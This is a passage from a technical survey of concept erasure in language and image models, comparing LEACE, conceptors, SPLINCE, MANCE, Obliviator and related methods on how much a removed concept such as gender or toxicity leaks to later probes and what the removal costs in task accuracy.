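| 2 | 5.0 / 7.8 | 8.4 / 8.4 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 / 4.0 | 1.5 / 2.5 | 3.0 / 8.4 | 8.5 / 8.5 |
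| 4 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 8.2 | 2.9 / 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 7.7 | 0.8 / 1.3 |

In Qwen, LEACE at β = 3 and orthogonal deletion at β = 4 suppress horses about equally, with scores of 3.0 and 2.9. The average score for the other concepts is 8.4 after LEACE but only 4.6 after orthogonal deletion. Since the level of removal is about the same, this difference is strong evidence for taking the covariance into account. LEACE is also better in Llama-2, but no strength removes horses without also damaging the other concepts, whose scores have fallen by half when the score for horses is close to zero.

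The row for β = 1 is more surprising. At this setting LEACE removes all the covariance between the edited activations and the label, yet both models wrote about horses almost exactly as before. Toxicity also barely changed, at 0.374 in Llama-2 and 0.275 in Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 0.371 and 0.265 without an edit.

The location of the edit probably explains much of this. The word "horse" in the prompt enters the shared channel directly, and editing the attention outputs doesn't delete it from there. Gaintseva and colleagues also fitted the edits on the last token of each prompt, so the guarantee may not hold for the tokens the model generates. At β = 3, the edit multiplies the difference between the class means by −2, so it succeeds at that strength by pushing the activations well past neutral rather than by removing the concept.

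The required strength also varied between concepts. At β = 3, LEACE reduced the horse score in Qwen2.5 7B from 8.7 to 0.6, but the dog score only from 8.7 to 7.8. Reducing the dog score to 0.6 required β = 5, and at that strength the average score for other concepts fell from 8.4 to 6.3. None of these experiments used a strength below 1, so they don't show whether partial erasure gives a better trade-off.

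The edits took effect at lower strengths in the image generator SDXL. At β = 1.5, both edits reduced the match between images and the word "horse" from 71.0 to about 50. Gaintseva and colleagues measured unintended changes to the images with FID, where a lower score is better.

| Images requested | LEACE, FID | Orthogonal deletion, FID |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 26.0 | 46.6 |
| Dog | 23.7 | 36.5 |
| Pig | 14.1 | 27.6 |
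| Motorcycle | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Legislator | 29.6 | 26.2 |

Orthogonal deletion changed pictures of cows most and pictures of motorcycles least, as expected if cows lie closer to horses. LEACE reduced these changes most for the animals, but it changed pictures of legislators slightly more than orthogonal deletion did, so its advantage does not extend to every concept.

Gaintseva and colleagues also replaced concepts instead of erasing them. With β = 2, LEACE turns horses into motorcycles, but it also turns motorcycles into horses, because it reverses the difference in both directions. In SDXL, the score for how well pictures of motorcycles match their name fell from 70.7 to 53.3. Their own method, MidSteer, requires the edited activations to covary with the horse label as the original ones did with the motorcycle label. It converted horses just as well and left the motorcycle score at 70.7.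 When an application can specify a replacement, MidSteer avoids some of the damage from overshooting.

These experiments compare LEACE with orthogonal deletion, and the conceptor experiments of 2026 compare conceptors with adding vectors. Neither set tests I − C against LEACE in text generation, so the claim that conceptors remove concepts with less damage than LEACE is based on an analogy with steering. A useful test would fit both operators on the same texts, apply them at the same layer, adjust their strengths until they suppress the target equally, and then compare how well the model still predicts unrelated text.

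### Preserving a named task

When the main worry is damage to one known task, the edit can protect that task explicitly. SPLICE, introduced earlier as an alternative to LEACE, does this; the version of *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings calls it SPLINCE. It minimizes the same average squared edit as LEACE, but under two conditions:

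PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy,

where z is the concept to remove and y is the task to protect. The first is LEACE's own condition. The second keeps the covariance between activations and task labels exactly as it was. The two conditions conflict if any direction of task covariance is also a direction of concept covariance, and then no solution exists.

In the two-feature example, the concept covaries only with the first feature, so its direction is (1, 0). Suppose the task covaries equally with both features, in the direction (1, 1). LEACE replaces x₁ with x₂/2, which changes the task direction to (0.5, 1). SPLINCE must map (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged. Only one matrix does both, and it replaces x₁ with x₂. The average squared edit is 2 for SPLINCE, compared with 1.5 for LEACE.

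The edit grows quickly as the task becomes more like the concept. If the task covariance points along (3, 1), SPLINCE has to replace x₁ with 3x₂, and the average squared edit rises to 14. This doesn't recover anything that LEACE lost, since both outputs depend only on x₂. SPLINCE uses x₂ to imitate the task signal that was in x₁, and may have to amplify x₂ considerably.

This can still help a classifier trained with a penalty on large weights, because the penalty makes it hard to use a signal that an edit has made faint. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* tested this on the biographies by removing gender and then training a classifier to recognize professors. The training sets varied in how often "professor" coincided with "male", and the test set had no such correlation. A second experiment used online comments in English, German and French. It removed information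 about which language a comment was in, then trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments.

In both cases, SPLINCE gave higher accuracy than LEACE and SAL when the correlation was strong. It also raised accuracy for the combination of task and concept where accuracy was lowest, such as female professors. With weaker correlations, the three methods had more similar accuracy. This is expected, because LEACE and SAL destroy more of the task covariance when it points in nearly the same direction as the concept covariance.

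The language-model experiments kept the output layer fixed. One compared the model's probabilities for "he" and "she" as the next word after sentence openings about professions, such as one about a plumber who wanted something. Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The goal was to remove the effect of the stereotype score while keeping the effect of the factual score.

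Each cell of the table gives the factor by which the odds of "he" change when the stereotype score rises by one unit, followed by the corresponding factor for the factual score. A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.20 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
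| SPLINCE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three edits removed most of the effect of stereotypes and left a slight effect in the opposite direction. SAL weakened the factual effect most. LEACE retained it better, particularly in the Llama 2 models, where it kept over 90 percent of the effect on a logarithmic scale. SPLINCE kept more than LEACE in every model, but it made the factual effect stronger than before the edit in both Llama 2 models, so preserving a covariance exactly evidently does not guarantee that behavior stays the same.

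In the second language-model experiment, Llama models had to work out which of two people, such as a mechanic and a clerk, a pronoun referred to. The edit removed information about whether the correct answer matched a gender stereotype and preserved the covariance with the 40 possible professions. SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other edits in two of the three models. The improvement was especially large for sentences that went against the stereotype.

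The amplification is visible in an experiment on photographs of faces. Holstege and colleagues removed smiling from the raw pixels while preserving information about whether the person wore glasses, in a sample where the two labels matched 90 percent of the time. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them. The edited images keep what a linear classifier needs to detect glasses, but they differ from the originals in more than the smile.

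The language-model results come from edits to the last layer, after which the model only converts activations into word probabilities. SPLINCE sometimes fails at middle layers, and Holstege and colleagues suggest protecting the directions the model uses there instead of the covariance with a task label. A large, amplified edit is riskier at middle layers because every later layer must process activations unlike those it was trained on.

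## Whether a removed concept can be recovered

A concept may still be recoverable after either kind of removal. Graded removal keeps some of every component, so a new probe can scale the remainder back up. Hard linear removal permanently destroys the chosen components, but a nonlinear probe may still find the concept in the remaining components.

### Graded edits can be undone exactly

At any finite aperture, the conceptor complement is I − C = λ(R + λI)⁻¹ with λ above zero. Its inverse is therefore

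(I − C)⁻¹ = (R + λI)/λ = I + α²R.

The inverse matrix always exists, and multiplying an edited activation by it recovers the original. At α = 1, a direction with a variance of 9 keeps a tenth of its component, and the inverse multiplies that tenth by ten.

For partial LEACE with two classes, write the edit as I − βM, where M = ssᵀΣ⁻¹/κ and κ = sᵀΣ⁻¹s. Multiplying M by itself gives M again, so

(I − βM)(I + [β/(1 − β)]M) = I.

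The second factor is the inverse, which exists for every β below 1 but not at β = 1, where its formula would require dividing by zero. The proof uses only M² = M, so it applies to partial versions of every hard projection.

Let P be either edit, with the mean set to zero for simplicity. If a linear probe with weights w scores the original activation as w·x, a probe with weights (P⁻¹)ᵀw gives the edited activation Px the same score. The best unrestricted linear probe is therefore as accurate after the edit as before it. A nonlinear probe can also apply P⁻¹ first to recover x. In exact arithmetic, leakage is the same at β = 0.99 as at β = 0, and it drops only at β = 1.

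Some nonlinear erasers have a similar weakness. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, criticize two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, for learning invertible functions that become nearly non-invertible only through training. Their own method uses a projection, which is non-invertible by construction.

### When the reversal fails in practice

Undoing the shrinkage also magnifies any noise that entered after the edit. Suppose two equally common classes have means of +1 and −1 along a direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. A gain of 0.1 reduces the means to ±0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.1. If later noise has a standard deviation of σ, the best probe's accuracy is

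Φ(0.1/√(0.01 + σ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

| Later noise, σ | Probe accuracy without the edit (%) | Probe accuracy at a gain of 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 84 | 76 |
| 1 | 76 | 54 |

Shrinkage alone does not lower the probe's score, and noise of 0.1 alone barely lowers it, but together they lower it by eight points. Later layers add a great deal to the shared channel, but only the part that a probe cannot predict from the other coordinates counts as noise, because the probe can subtract the rest.

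Rounding is one source of real noise. Many language models store activations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. Values between 8 and 16 are 1/16 apart in this format. If the entries of an activation are about that large and the concept is spread over many of them, rounding adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.018 along the concept's direction. This noise hardly matters at a gain of 0.1, but a conceptor with α = 10 would reduce the gain in this example to 0.005, and the probe's accuracy would fall to about 60 percent. A probe on activations in the standard 32-bit format, which rounds 65,536 times more finely, would still reach 84 percent. A strong graded edit may therefore appear to erase a concept in one format but not in another.

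A penalty on the probe's weights can also keep the probe from finding a concept that is still there, especially when a small training set contains chance patterns in larger coordinates. Stopping training early has a similar effect. At a gain of 0.1, the probe needs a weight ten times as large, but the gradient for that weight is a tenth as large, so plain gradient descent takes about a hundred times as many steps. Whitening the edited activations before training the probe removes this disadvantage.

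Statistical measures of dependence can mislead in the same way. Several nonlinear erasers minimize the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures correlations between smooth functions of the activation and functions of the label. With suitable functions, its true value is zero only if the activation and the label are independent. But Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that shrinking the activations can push HSIC toward zero without removing any information, if the smoothness scale of the functions stays fixed. Adjusting that scale to the typical distance between activations corrects for uniform shrinkage, but not for shrinking one direction among many, as graded removal does.

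The model's own layers have fixed weights, so they can't scale the signal back up as a new probe can. But normalization can undo part of the shrinkage. Many transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before passing it to a layer, so if I − C halves an activation's length, the rescaling doubles every component and a gain of 0.1 acts like 0.2. This particularly affects conceptors because they shrink the high-variance directions, which often account for much of an activation's length.

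### What equal means leave behind

LEACE equalizes the class means, which meets the condition of the guardedness theorem, but it leaves other differences between the classes in place. Suppose women and men both have a mean of zero along some direction, but the standard deviation is 1 for women and 3 for men. A rule that classifies activations far from zero as men's is then right 74 percent of the time.

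A concept may remain recoverable even after the spread is equalized as well. Suppose women's activations are +1 half the time and −1 half the time, while men's are 0 three quarters of the time and +2 or −2 one eighth of the time each. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, yet a nonlinear probe can tell them apart perfectly.

Researchers had seen before LEACE that erasure could be superficial. In 2018, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict the writer's demographic group. The adversary's accuracy fell to near chance, but new classifiers trained afterwards could still recover the demographic group. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Goldberg found that words with similar gender stereotypes still clustered together in word embeddings after debiasing.

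### Nonlinear leakage in 13 language models

*MANCE*, from July 2026, is the broadest recent test of nonlinear leakage. It covers 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. For each model, it edits middle-layer activations to remove one of three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy, or whether annotators labeled a response safe. The controls are profession, answer preference and helpfulness. After each edit, *MANCE* trains a new neural network with one hidden layer to predict the concept.

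The paper's own eraser, also called MANCE, rests on the idea that natural activations lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that follows this surface should damage other information less than one that leaves it. Each of the 60 rounds works as follows:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the one being edited, and compute the main directions in which they vary.
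2. Take the gradient of a nonlinear concept probe, which is the direction that changes its prediction fastest, and keep only the part along those local directions.
3. Weight that part toward the directions in which the neighbors vary most.
4. Reduce the activation's component along the resulting direction, moving it by no more than a tenth of the average distance to its neighbors.

A new probe replaces the old one every eight rounds because the edits may expose other traces of the concept. A stronger version first applies LEACE, then deletes the two directions along which the classes differ most in spread.

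The table gives average leakage under two of the damage budgets introduced earlier. The numbers in parentheses show how many of the 39 combinations of model and concept met the budget.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point budget | Leakage, 5-point budget |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (38) | 13.7 (39) |
| LEACE and spread deletion | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
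| MANCE alone | 5.3 (35) | 1.8 (39) |
| LEACE, then MANCE | 1.4 (38) | 0.7 (39) |
| LEACE and spread deletion, then MANCE | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (38) |

LEACE and INLP leave substantial leakage even though they meet the budgets almost everywhere. So their problem is the kind of information they remove, and a looser budget doesn't help. Applying MANCE after either of them removes most of the remaining leakage.

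The figure of 0.0 averages signed deviations from the majority guess, so results slightly below the guess offset results slightly above it. Of the 38 combinations, 34 were within half a point of the majority guess. The evaluating probe was weaker than the probes MANCE trained against (128 hidden units and 200 training steps, compared with 512 and 800), so a stronger probe might recover more. The results for Obliviator are also inconsistent, since another summary in the paper counts only 13 of its 39 combinations as within the 1-point budget and puts their leakage at zero.

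The evidence for the curved-surface idea is weaker than the evidence for the method. When the edits ignored the surface, leakage at the 5-point budget was 10.0 points and only 32 combinations met the budget. But that variant also replaced the individual limits on movement with a single step size for all activations, so either change could explain the difference.

MANCE takes about eight minutes per concept on a current GPU, while LEACE takes a few seconds. To edit a new activation, MANCE must also search stored natural activations for its neighbors, so it would be hard to run at every token a chatbot generates.

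### Gender resists linear removal more than sycophancy does

Averages over concepts hide a large contrast. The table shows leakage in Mistral 7B at a 3-point budget.

| Method | Gender | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 31.2 | 37.0 |
| INLP | 29.5 | 0.3 |
| LEACE and spread deletion | 27.6 | 0.0 |
| Obliviator | 24.6 | 0.3 |
| LEACE and spread deletion, then MANCE | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Linear edits were enough to remove sycophancy, though LEACE alone was not. Across all 13 models, a nonlinear probe still predicted sycophancy with 69.3 percent accuracy after LEACE. Deleting two more directions lowered this to 56.3 percent, close to the 56.0 percent achieved by always guessing the majority class. Most of what LEACE missed was evidently a difference in spread along a couple of directions, which a projection can delete.

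For gender, probe accuracy was 74.3 percent after the first of the same two steps and 68.7 percent after the second, compared with 53.9 percent for guessing the majority class. Only MANCE closed that gap, and it lowered profession accuracy by an average of 1.4 points when a loss of up to 5 points was allowed. Under that limit, MANCE brought gender to chance in 12 of the 13 models, but under a 1-point limit it did so in only 3. These results support the main text of *MANCE*, which describes gender as the nonlinear case and sycophancy as the linear one, although one appendix reverses the two labels.

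Gender is probably harder because it is correlated with profession, the control. Another experiment, on photographs of faces, varied the correlation between target and control while erasing 40 attributes such as smiling. The full MANCE procedure met the 1-point budget for 39 attributes when the controls were the five attributes least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the five most correlated.

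### What complete erasure costs

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* plots task accuracy against leakage throughout the erasure, which shows how the damage builds up in a way that a single final result would not. Leakage is how well the best of several kinds of nonlinear probe predicts the unwanted label. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to reduce the HSIC between the activations and that label. After each network, it rearranges the output so that the next one can more easily find the information worth keeping.

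Obliviator brought these probes close to chance on biographies and on two tasks involving tweets. The best rival methods left them 8 to 12 points above chance on activations from unmodified language models, and 12 to 14 points above chance on activations from models fine-tuned for the task.

When Obliviator had the task labels, it removed information about race from tweets with little loss of task accuracy. Without the labels, it had to preserve the activations in general, and task accuracy fell further, particularly near complete erasure. Erasure also reduced accuracy more when the samples were skewed, for example when most of the happy tweets came from one racial group.

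The trade-off also depended on the language model. GPT-2's curve for gender and profession resembled BERT's, while Llama and DeepSeek kept more profession accuracy at the same leakage. With profession labels, complete erasure from DeepSeek lowered accuracy only slightly. The large loss of accuracy in BERT must therefore come partly from how BERT represents gender and profession, not only from the correlation between them in the data.

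LEOPARD, the method from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, sets the strength of removal more directly, through the number of dimensions it keeps. It searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of activations look the same in every class. In the cascaded version, a LEACE-based projection first equalizes the class means.

In BERT's representations of biographies, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions reduced gender accuracy from 99.4 to 55.9 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for always guessing the majority gender. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 65.5 percent. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered gender accuracy by another 1.8 points and profession accuracy by another 11.4. Hiding gender from nonlinear probes with a projection therefore requires deleting far more dimensions than hiding it from linear probes, for which LEACE needs to delete only one.

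The classifier became fairer well before gender was fully erased. With 350 dimensions left, the gap in true positive rates between men and women had fallen from 0.156 to 0.104, and profession accuracy was still 72.7 percent. Cutting down to 50 dimensions narrowed the gap only to 0.082 and lowered accuracy to 54.1 percent. Someone who wants a fairer classifier could reasonably stop at 350 dimensions, although other people's probes could still recover gender at that point.

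Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured how much effort a probe needs to extract the concept, using the minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. It rose from 2.7 to about 193 kilobits after LEOPARD and to 237 after FaRM. Yet probes were slightly more accurate after FaRM than after LEOPARD, at 58.8 percent, so how hard a concept is to extract can depend on the measure.

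### Limits that apply to every method

Some of the damage from erasing a concept is unavoidable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that when the edited activation is completely independent of the concept A, it can keep at most H(X | A) of the information in the original activation X. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known.

Suppose there are four equally likely activations, two from women and two from men. Identifying one takes two bits, one for gender and one to distinguish between the two activations of that gender. An eraser can map the first activation of each gender to one output and the second to another. This removes the gender bit and keeps the other bit, which is the most the bound allows. Keeping 1.5 bits would leak at least half a bit about gender, because any information above the bound must be about the concept.

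A one-to-one map within each class reaches the bound when the classes' distributions are the same apart from the names of their members. Otherwise, the method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assigns some outputs at random and keeps less information. The theory assumes finitely many possible activations and no overlap between the classes. It also gives every bit of information equal weight and ignores geometry, so an edit could reach the bound but scramble the activations so much that a language model's later layers couldn't use them.

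Completely removing a concept from activations limits how accurately a classifier can use them for a task correlated with that concept. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and 80 percent of the women but only 20 percent of the men are nurses. If the activations contain no information about gender, any classifier must label the same share of each group as nurses. Whatever that share is, the classifier will be wrong about at least 30 percent of people.

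The same reasoning gives a rough limit for the biographies. Without erasure, a classifier assigned women and men to each profession at different rates, and these differences summed to 0.57 over the 28 professions. If women's and men's actual professions differ about as much, even an otherwise perfect classifier would lose about 13 points once the activations were completely independent of gender. Losses of 20 points or more, as with FaRM and KRaM, therefore suggest that better methods are possible.

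### Methods from autumn 2026

Two recent methods try to remove only the concept. In October 2026, Simai and colleagues proposed an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses each activation and a decoder network reconstructs it. The decoder also receives the concept label, so the encoding doesn't have to contain it. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between the encoding and the label, and the penalty's weight sets the strength of removal.

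The encoding provably keeps everything except the concept if reconstruction is exact and both the encoding and everything else are independent of the concept. But profession is not independent of gender, and training doesn't guarantee exact reconstruction or an encoding independent of the concept. In a simulation, a four-valued concept was gradually made more correlated with one of three hidden variables. As the correlation grew, the encoding lost information about that variable but kept the other two almost intact. Probes for the concept stayed near chance throughout.

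*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) predicts each activation's class and then applies an invertible transformation specific to that class, designed to give all classes the same bell-shaped distribution. Someone who knows the class, such as a person's gender, could therefore recover the original activation, but the edited activation should not reveal the class by itself. Misclassified activations go through the wrong transformation, so classification errors limit the erasure.

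The table compares results for BERT's biographies. They come from three papers with somewhat different probes, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Gender accuracy after erasure (%) | Profession accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
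| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| MUtE | near the majority guess | 70.2 |
| Autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The autoencoder loses about 6 points of profession accuracy, less than a third of what Obliviator loses at similar leakage. It left more of the concept in Llama, where profession accuracy stayed at about 81 percent but probes still predicted gender with about 63 percent accuracy. Methods have improved considerably since 2025, but no practical method is guaranteed to prevent every probe from recovering the concept. Saillenfest describes nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

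The autoencoder's encodings also can't replace activations inside a language model, because later layers need input in the original format. Decoding every encoding with the same concept value would in principle restore that format without adding back information about the concept, since the result would depend only on the encoding. For text generation, Simai and colleagues instead added the difference between the decoder's nontoxic and toxic reconstructions to the final activations of Qwen2.5 7B. Average toxicity fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small loss of fluency. This is evidence that the method can steer text generation, but they did not test whether a probe could still detect toxicity in the edited activations.

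### Later layers and retraining

A running model may recover a concept that a probe cannot find in saved activations. Later layers can copy the concept from tokens that the edit missed, which is why concept scrubbing edits every layer. Editing every token may not be enough either. Suppose two tokens each carry a value of +1 or −1, with matching signs for women and opposite signs for men. Each value alone is independent of gender, but an attention layer that combines them can recover gender exactly.

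Detecting this kind of reconstruction requires putting the edited activations back into the model and training new probes at later layers. If those probes do better than one trained on the same token right after the edit, the model has restored some of the concept.

Changing the model's weights can also recover a removed concept. If someone has merged a conceptor's complement into a weight matrix W, multiplying the stored matrix W(I − C) by I + α²R restores W without training. Multiplication can't undo a hard projection, but the model could still relearn the concept through further training.

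Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, measured how well a model relearns erased facts about topics such as Harry Potter. They erased a topic from the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model on a few paragraphs about it. With earlier erasure methods, this training brought accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the topic back to 70 to 76 percent, where chance is 25 percent. When they also removed the topic from the token embeddings (the vectors that represent words at the model's input), accuracy after retraining was only 35 percent with their best method.
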